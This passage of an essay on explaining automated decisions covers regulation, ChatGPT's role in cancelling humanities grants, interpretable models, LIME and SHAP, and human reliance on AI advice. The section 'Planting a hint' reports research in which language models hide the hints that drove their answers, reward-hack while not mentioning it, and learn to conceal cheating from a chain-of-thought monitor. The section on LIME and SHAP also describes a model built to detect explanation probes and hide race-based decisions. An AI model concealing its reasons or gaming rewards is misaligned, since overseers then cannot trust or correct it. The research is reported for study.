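From January 2027, California's privacy regulations cover automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The first condition requires some explanation of the system, but in a decision about a job, that explanation goes to the manager, not the worker. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce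 the regulations.

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, wants banks and insurers to explain their models to it. Its guideline on model risk takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as older statistical models. Banks and insurers will have to keep a list of the models they use, rate how much harm each could do, have the riskier ones reviewed before use and monitor them afterwards. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that they had less than a year to prepare.

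The guideline requires something close to the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning wanted for doctors, and also a justification for relying on the model at all. Only the regulator can enforce it, and it does not entitle a customer who is refused a mortgage to reasons. It could still protect her from faults she would never discover. A reviewer who assessed Robodebt as a model under the guideline would have asked for evidence that averaged incomes match what people earn in each fortnight, but no such evidence existed.

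### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Officials can also take their reasons from a language model. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Scholarly organisations sued, and in March 2026 the *New York Times* described court records showing how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up under Elon Musk, chose grants to cancel. One of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. He requested a yes or no and an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. For a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labour during the Holocaust, ChatGPT's answer was yes, with the explanation that the film amplified marginalised voices.

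ChatGPT gave a reason with every answer and people made the final decisions, but both the reasons and the human review had little value. ChatGPT had only a short description to go on, and a reviewer who reads one sentence about a project can't tell whether that sentence is fair to it. ChatGPT's reasons did help to explain what the staff did, since the staff relied on them, whether or not they also reflected what had led ChatGPT to answer yes.

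To justify the cancellation, the agency would have had to explain why a connection with diversity was a lawful ground for ending a grant it had already awarded, and why a film about forced labour in the Holocaust had the kind of connection that mattered. No 120-character answer could do that, and the officials, not the AI system, owed the explanation.

The grant-holders found out about ChatGPT's answers only through the lawsuit. The government's internal records in the census case also came out because people sued. Neither group needed a right to an explanation from a machine, because a court could make the government hand over its files.

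## Whether a system can report its actual reasons

A court that obtained a neural network's weights instead of an agency's files would learn almost nothing about why the network turned someone down. Developers who want a system's actual reasons can build a model that people can read, use a separate tool to explain an opaque model, or have a language model write down its reasoning.

### Four lines against 130 questions

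The best-known argument for readable models comes from the computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 pieces of information, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin sets this list beside it:

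- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

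share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.005, a further rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error to earn its place.

Rudin calls the list and COMPAS equally accurate. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared COMPAS with lists almost identical to Rudin's, using records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. Over ten rounds of training and testing, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Neither figure is impressive, because predicting "no arrest" every time would have been right for the 54 per cent of people who were not charged with a new crime within two years.

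This comparison is weaker evidence about opaque machine learning than it seems because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably read it if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence. They tried eight other learning algorithms on the same records, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none was significantly more accurate than the short list.

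Being readable does not make the short list fair. It never mentions race, but like COMPAS it wrongly predicts arrest more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black people in the records were younger on average and had more recorded offences. A defendant's lawyer can at least see that age and past offences decide the outcome, and argue about whether they should.

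She can also check the inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the 130 answers on each form, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With a list that uses age, sex and prior offences, the defendant can spot a mistake himself.

Rudin gives a general reason to expect that simple models will often do as well as complicated ones. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and she calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is plausible, though it doesn't guarantee such a model for any given problem. This variety is also awkward for applicants, because two lenders could use equally accurate, readable models and give the same woman different but true reasons for refusing her.

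### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits the claim mainly to data in which each column already means something, such as age or income. The evidence largely supports her for such data, provided that "interpretable" includes more than the simplest models.

Like logistic regression, additive models calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a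 score of 0.8430 for an additive model and at most 0.8440 for the other models, which included much larger neural networks. The additive model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the networks took about 19 minutes.

The simplest models can do much worse. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.782 on one dataset, where XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.815. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 there, so a lender that tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance it would lose by using a readable model.

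A model can also be readable in principle but unreadable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the curves and contour maps in additive models are often so jagged that an expert can't compare them with what she knows. He restricts every component to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. On bicycle-hire data, a model with 15 such components had a typical error of 66, about a third higher than the 49 of a standard additive model that also used pairs of inputs. On several other datasets the difference was small.

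Interpretable models can also take longer to develop. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and more expertise, but thinks these burdens are small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about somebody's freedom. She suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task, so they would at least have to try building one.

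### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk shows what people can gain by reading a model's rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One kind learned written rules, and the researchers noticed a rule that a history of asthma meant lower risk. They found the mistake there, although writers usually describe the case as a neural network caught making a mistake. The researchers concluded that the networks, trained on the same patients, had certainly learned this too.

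The networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived.) The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care and survived more often, a network could have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that they could change.

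Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model that included some pairs of inputs on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these patients, so a model that doctors could inspect now had most of the networks' advantage. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients were also treated earlier and more aggressively.

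Doctors who see such a pattern can delete it, but they first have to recognise it as wrong, and the model doesn't contain the fact that asthmatics went straight to intensive care. Doctors might well leave in a harmful pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

### Kidneys that nobody accepts in time

A recent study of donated kidneys measures both what is lost by using a readable model and what people can find in it. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators normally offer a kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates in the meantime. They can place it faster by offering it out of order, but then they pass over people who were ahead in the queue.

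Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to estimate p, the probability that somebody accepts a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 for leaving that order needlessly. The expected penalties are then 1 − p and 0.5p. These are equal when p is ⅔, so a coordinator should consider leaving the normal order when p is lower.

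Two sets of readable rules made the recommendation only when the uncertainty in their estimates couldn't change it. They decided 93.5 per cent of 21,574 test cases, and XGBoost, standing in for a human expert, decided the rest. The combination was right 80.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for XGBoost alone, and its average cost was 9.1 per cent higher. In the 79 per cent of cases where both sets of rules supported the same action, they did almost as well as XGBoost.

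The gap is small but may matter to patients. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys that had looked reasonably good, the readable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, a difference of 159. Nobody knows how many of those extra kidneys a surgeon could have transplanted.

These accuracy figures also measure agreement with past decisions, which may have been mistaken. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues were able to use a language model to compare all 113 with medical research. It proposed reversing eight. Six of those sent kidneys out of sequence because of signs of acute injury, although recent studies suggest that these kidneys can do well after transplant. This was a trial run, and doctors still have to check the proposals. If they agree, the system should depart from past practice in those cases, even though its accuracy score would fall.

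### How LIME and SHAP explain an opaque model

A lender that keeps its opaque network can apply a post hoc tool to each refusal. LIME works as follows:

1. It takes the refused applicant's data and makes many slightly altered copies, with a little more income here or a little less debt there.
2. It runs every copy through the network and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant.
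4. It fits a simple formula to these results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs.
5. It reports the formula's weights as the explanation.

Babic and colleagues compare this formula to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere. Suppose the network scores debt d, in thousands, as 30 − (d − 10)²/10, because people with moderate debt have usually shown that they can repay. A woman who owes 4 thousand scores 26.4. Near that point her score rises by about 1.2 for each extra thousand of debt, so LIME would list debt as a factor in her favour. If she trusted this and borrowed another 12 thousand, the straight line would give a score of 40.8, but her actual score would still be 26.4.

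SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It borrows a method from game theory for sharing a joint cost, such as the fare when two people take one taxi. Suppose a network estimates a 10 per cent risk of default when it knows nothing particular about an applicant. With only her low income, the estimate is 20 per cent. With only her high debt it is 15 per cent, and with both it is 40 per cent. The contribution of each input depends on which one the calculation adds first:

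| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Debt first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 30, the difference between her estimate and the starting point. She can't use them to work out what would happen if she changed something, even though they look like a complete account. If her debt went back to being unremarkable, her estimate would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, a drop of 20 points, although the Shapley value for her debt is 12.5. With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so SHAP normally estimates the averages.

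Rudin objects to all such tools, arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. The objection holds for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but not for counterfactual explanations, which are meant to explain much less.

Her examples of misleading explanations are harder to answer. One heatmap tool, given a photograph of a husky, highlighted nearly the same areas as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the "Siberian husky" heatmap would probably have found it convincing.

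An approximation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses certain information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula of the wrong form can give race a weight it doesn't have in the original model.

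A model can be built to hide its reasons from explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues did this with a model that classified defendants purely by race. Both tools explain a decision by testing the model on altered copies of the input, which often combine values that no real person has. The model therefore included a program that predicted whether an input was a real person or an altered copy. It classified real people by race and copies by an irrelevant feature. LIME then reported the irrelevant feature as the most important one. SHAP was harder to fool, but it could also be made to understate the importance of race.

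An auditor could have exposed this model by comparing its decisions about real defendants of different races. The tools failed because they explained its behaviour on invented defendants.

### Planting a hint

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could leave out what actually determined the answer, much as shoppers in the stocking study never mentioned the position of the pair they chose.

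Researchers test whether a model reports its actual reasons by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and it answers B. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and this time it answers C. If the model switches to the hinted answer far more often than it changes its answer by chance, the hint must be responsible. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the professor.

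In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint about the answers to questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 per cent of the time. One hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system, which is the kind of thing a supervisor would most want to know about. Claude mentioned that hint in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent. Chains of thought that left hints out tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

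In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These rates are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test also makes chains of thought look less useful than they are, because a model can copy a professor's answer without any intermediate steps and so doesn't need to write anything about him. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a task is hard enough that a model can complete it only by working through it in writing, the relevant steps have to appear in the text. In their experiments, models that needed the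 text in this way had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read it.

This is reassuring about elaborate fraud, which takes planning, but it helps a refused loan applicant much less. A language model could mark her down for her name or address in a single step, without writing about it.

Training can also make the text less informative. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. A lender that trained its model to give only respectable reasons could easily get the same result by accident.

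### Reading the activations

If the written reasons are unreliable, researchers can look at the calculations behind them. They usually start by finding directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable ideas, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers then change an item and check whether the output changes as expected.

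Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied such methods to a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. This correctly justifies the answer but misdescribes how the model reached it.

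The researchers also gave the model a calculation it couldn't do and suggested that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, and the model wrote 0.8 as the result of the step before. The researchers traced this number back to the suggestion and found that the model had worked backward from 4 to get it. Someone reading only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation.

By 2026 researchers had used such methods well beyond chatbots, for example with the probes in the chess network Maia-2. *XNNTab* builds the dictionary into the predictor, so its output is a weighted sum of items people can try to name. On the dataset where logistic regression scored 0.358, XNNTab scored 0.955, close to XGBoost's 0.974. On another dataset, XNNTab scored 0.878 and XGBoost scored 0.942.

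Lindsey and colleagues reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained a simplified copy of the model. A lender could not yet promise every refused applicant such an explanation. An auditor could still use the methods to check something specific, such as whether a model represents an applicant's ethnicity and whether suppressing that representation changes its decisions.

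### Patterns without names

Researchers who find an item in the dictionary still have to say what it is. They usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and choose a phrase that fits, though sometimes no phrase fits well.

Suppose a lender's network lowers the scores of 100 applicants because of a combination of spending dates, job changes and account balances that has no name. Ninety of them also have unstable employment, so the lender tells all 100 that this was the reason. That explanation is false for the ten with stable employment and doubtful for the other 90. If one of the 90 found a permanent job but her spending dates and balances still fitted the pattern, her score might not change.

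This suggests a test for a correct explanation, whether or not its words are familiar. Somebody who has the explanation should be able to predict what the system would do if the facts were different. The explanation "unstable employment" fails this test. A page of exact conditions might pass, but the applicant could hardly use it to plan her life or argue with the lender.

People can sometimes acquire the missing concept. Most of the public can't follow the evidence for a new particle, but physicists can because they have spent years learning the necessary ideas. The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's positions before anyone had named the idea behind them. Credit risk specialists might similarly study a few hundred examples of the lender's pattern and give it a name. They might then find out whether it is a sensible new concept that reflects something about a person's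 ability to repay, or an indirect way of detecting recent immigrants.

Until someone has done this work, the lender can't say whether the pattern is a good reason to refuse anyone. It can still tell the applicant truthfully which changes would have altered her result. It can also train a second model without the unnamed pattern and measure how much less accurate that model is.

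## Whether explanations improve decisions, and what the public prefers

Suppose the lender identifies the unnamed pattern and can give its loan officers a true explanation of every score. An officer still has to decide whether to follow each score, and she may not decide any better than before.

People who think performance is enough usually measure the performance of the system alone. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that even people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations. He starts from their standard that a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough, which he compares to John Rawls's view of criminal trials. In high-risk settings, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the system's output, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight. A more accurate system therefore helps only if that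 person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Buijsman thinks people do this badly without explanations. He adds that an institution will find it harder to correct its mistakes if nobody knows the reasoning behind them.

### Hotel reviews and job applications

Buijsman's first example is an experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Each of 200 people recruited online saw 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented by paid writers. They first judged on their own whether each review was genuine, then saw a program's verdict and could change their answer. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision. In the group that saw only the verdicts, accuracy was 55.5 per cent before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it. Buijsman gives the program's accuracy as 86 per cent and concludes that people wasted good advice.

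The advice they saw was much worse than that. The program was right about 86 per cent of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right about exactly half.

People in the experiment still could hardly tell good advice from bad. They kept their answer 72 per cent of the time when they were right and the program was wrong, and 70 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the program was right.

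These rates give a rough idea of what would happen with an ordinary mix of reviews. Suppose a person is right 55 per cent of the time, the program is right 86 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right about 47.3 per cent of reviews, only the person is right about 7.7 per cent, and only the program about 38.7 per cent. If she keeps her answer as often as people did in the experiment, her final accuracy is

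0.473 + 0.077 × 0.72 + 0.387 × 0.30 ≈ 0.64.

The advice improves her accuracy by nine points, but the program alone would have been 22 points more accurate than she is. Buijsman's conclusion still holds, but it now depends on a calculation that assumes people would behave the same way with better advice.

His other main example is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that needed mathematics. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had recommendations from a system that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or always, and they knew how accurate their system was. Recruiters with the 75 per cent system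 spent more time on each application than those with the 85 per cent system, and Dell'Acqua reports that they also judged more accurately.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's tables that recruiters made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker system and 74.4 per cent with the better one. Both systems helped, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

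Dell'Acqua explains his result with a model of effort. Suppose a recruiter thinks an application is worth checking only if the machine has more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If that chance is 12 per cent for every applicant, she checks them all and gets them all right. If a better machine lowers it to 8 per cent, she checks none and gets 8 per cent wrong. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always gives the right answer, but recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

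Recruiters who had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. Instead, they overruled it often enough to lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference between the two systems would replicate, because it was barely statistically significant and the instructions described the systems in different words as well as with different numbers.

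Collins's advice is a problem for Buijsman, since someone who cares only about outcomes could close the gap by removing the recruiter instead of giving her an explanation. But Dell'Acqua could measure his system's accuracy, which was 85 per cent, only because he had everyone's test results. Employers who want a good colleague have no such results, so they can't know how much they would gain by letting the software decide.

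Other studies that Buijsman cites show people relying too much or too little on AI. In one, people told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, and those told it was 60 per cent accurate still agreed 75 per cent of the time. In another, consultants used GPT-4 for business problems where it lacked important context, and their answers were 23 per cent worse than those of colleagues who worked without GPT-4. Consultants given a short training session in using it did worse than those who had no training.

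The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

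### Following more advice, good and bad

In the hotel experiment, a second group also saw the words that had most influenced the program, highlighted by the explanation tool LIME. When these people were wrong and the program was right, they changed their answer 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in the first group. When they were right and the program was wrong, they kept their answer 69 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 72 per cent. Their accuracy rose from 53.9 to 56.3 per cent, while the first group's fell slightly. With the ordinary mix of reviews, the same calculation gives about 68 per cent instead of 64.

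The study that Buijsman uses to show that accuracy is not enough also offers some support for explanations. But the explanations did not help people catch the program's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a person check the program.

Newer experiments have found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

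An explanation can improve people's reliance on a system without teaching them which advice to trust. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a person follows its advice 70 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. She responds correctly in 62 cases, following 56 correct recommendations and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If an explanation makes her follow all advice 75 per cent of the time, she responds correctly in 65 cases, following 60 correct recommendations and rejecting 5 wrong ones. But if the system later gets worse and is right in only 40 cases, the same increase in following reduces her correct responses from 46 to 45.

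Some explanations increase misplaced trust. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples were less likely to reject wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an estimated range of 1 to about 25 per cent. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment with language models in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

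Buijsman accepts that the usual tools, such as scores for each input, have improved decisions little or not at all in experiments. He replies that people who saw these explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do. The tools had therefore failed to give them any understanding, so the experiments can't show what understanding would achieve. This is a fair defence, but it leaves his main claim about explanations largely untested.

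Some evidence suggests that explanations can improve decisions. In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when they received explanations designed to make the answers easier to check. In another study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers came to rely on it more than those who also received explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

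The mixed results make sense if an explanation helps only when the reader has something to compare it with. A loan officer who reads that a debt of 10 thousand lowered the score can look at the application and see that the applicant owes 4 thousand, but she can't check a statement that spending dates mattered. The hotel experiment was closer to the second case. According to *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people working alone had reached at most 62 per cent accuracy on such reviews in an earlier study, while a simple model reached about 87 per cent. Most people don't know which words indicate an invented review, so highlighting them does little to help people judge whether the program is right.

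People may make better decisions when told an AI system's track record than when given an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment and found that people were better at judging when to follow the model if they were told its accuracy than if they were shown a heatmap of influential words. This supports relying on track records, at least for users who know little about the task. Most of the experiments in this section tested such users on low-stakes questions, and an experienced loan officer or doctor might get more from an explanation.

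Buijsman's point about correcting mistakes holds however people react in the first few seconds after seeing an output. An applicant who accepts the facts behind a decision can't challenge the reasoning unless she knows what it was. Developers can sometimes do without an explanation. When a Tesla mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess that the moon's colour and shape had caused the error. Subtler faults are harder to guess, but Buijsman admits that the hope of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often do little except retrain the system on different data.

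### Explaining the decision without the system

A strict demand for explainable systems would keep opaque ones out of all high-risk decisions, because Buijsman thinks nobody can yet explain them properly. He proposes a weaker requirement, that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. They can usually do this if the system does something other than propose the decision itself. He gives three examples:

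- For patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor bases her diagnosis on the test results, which she can explain.
- In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, the woman went for further tests.
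- A health insurer lets software pay claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the rest without any help from AI, and can explain every rejection.

The independence in the screening trial is important. If the radiologist and the system each catch 80 of 100 cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96. If the radiologist sees the system's answer first and copies it, they catch only 80. Combining independent readings also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy women, together they flag almost 10 per cent. In the trial, according to Buijsman, the arrangement caught more cancers and saved a lot of work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) claims more generally, based partly on data on hotel reviews, that combining independent judgements is more accurate than giving people AI advice.

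A lender could copy the insurer. Software would approve the safest applicants, and a loan officer who never saw the scores would decide on the others and give her own reasons. The lender could not let software refuse anyone, or show the officer a recommended refusal to sign. A hospital could use software to estimate how long a kidney will remain usable, but not to put Tom in place 57. Employers would have more difficulty. Software could suggest applicants the recruiter had overlooked, but if she can interview only ten people, each one it adds takes someone else's place.

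The proposal also seems to permit too much. The Dutch tax authority's model only chose which families officials would check, so officials could explain a demand for repayment by citing the rule about missing payments, without mentioning the model. But the model still directed checks at people partly because of their nationality. A lender that copied the insurer could do similar harm if its software sent mostly immigrants to the slower human process. Buijsman would have the insurer check the accuracy of its automatic payments, but it would also need to check who doesn't get one.

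The employee may also be less independent than she seems. She doesn't see a score, but she knows that the software chose not to pay any of the claims on her desk. The insurer tries to keep this from prejudicing her by presenting the claims as complicated ones that need human attention. It could test whether that works by mixing in some claims the software would have paid.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite these problems, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject it. His remaining objections would then concern people's control over their own lives and their ability to challenge individual decisions.

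### Doctors who won't use an opaque system

An accurate system does no good if the people it is meant for refuse to use it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) make this point in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* in reply to London, who calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models in medicine a "lethal prejudice". If doctors prefer models they can understand, developers have a reason to build them, even if the preference is only a prejudice.

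Suppose doctors alone are right about 80 per cent of patients. An opaque system is right about 90 per cent, but only 40 per cent of doctors use it. An interpretable one is right about 87 per cent, and 80 per cent of doctors use it. If those who use a system always follow it, the overall results are

opaque system: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 84 per cent
interpretable system: 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 80 = 85.6 per cent.

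The less accurate system helps more patients. If half the doctors used the opaque one, it would reach 85 per cent, and if 60 per cent used it, it would be ahead. The argument therefore depends on how strong the doctors' preference is, and a hospital might change their minds with a good clinical trial. Doctors may also end up using different systems from the ones they tell researchers they want. MYCIN could explain itself, as physicians said they wanted, but still faced practical obstacles to everyday use.

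Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors can be right to prefer interpretable systems. A more accurate diagnosis does not necessarily make a patient healthier, because the outcome depends on what doctors and patients do with it. They cite a study in which some medical practitioners only wanted the system to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine themselves. One thought the system didn't have to be very accurate. Such a doctor may care more about why the system picked an area than about how often it is right.

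They don't think post hoc tools can meet this need. If a tool highlights the part of a breast scan that led to a high-risk rating, a doctor who has already looked there and disagrees learns almost nothing that could change her mind. They therefore argue for models that doctors can follow directly. Their argument is strongest where such models lose little accuracy, as with the additive model for pneumonia. For images, developers may have no equally accurate model that doctors can follow, so a hospital has to weigh what patients would lose from lower accuracy against the number of doctors who would ignore a system they can't follow.

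### What citizens' juries and surveys found

Patients and applicants may want different things than doctors and loan officers do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports on two British citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public. The jurors met for five days, heard from experts and voted on which of three AI systems they preferred in each of four situations. The systems differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain themselves.

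The jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical situations, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Those who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of decisions on people and the chance to make services more efficient. Those who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations would make bias easier to find and correct.

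The difference between medicine and recruitment fits the distinction between the chess player and the loan applicant. A hospital can find out whether a patient had a stroke, but an employer can't check its rejections in the same way. Kidney allocation fits less well because people disagree about who should get a kidney, but jurors asked about matching may think mostly about whether the transplant will work.

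Surveys also suggest that people would give up explanations for accuracy in a wider range of situations. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 people in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. People liked interpretable systems regardless of accuracy, and thought interpretability was more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy in those conditions, they put accuracy first.

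This seems to conflict with the juries' views on criminal justice, where the stakes are also high. The methods may explain some of the difference, since jurors spent days discussing particular uses and could think about what a defendant might do with an explanation. But 36 people are too few to show what the British public would prefer after similar discussion.

Both methods also asked people to assume that giving up an explanation would get them the system's full accuracy. If a doctor or recruiter makes the final decision, that decision may be much less accurate than the system. It would be fairer to tell people how accurate the final decisions are with and without an explanation, if anyone had measured this.

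People may also want room to negotiate a decision, which neither accuracy nor an explanation provides. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States to discuss systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and law enforcement. The participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgements. They also valued what the researchers call negotiability, which means being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. For example, a credit applicant with unusually low rent may understand her score and still want to talk to somebody who can take the rent into account.

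## Recognising a socially unacceptable conclusion

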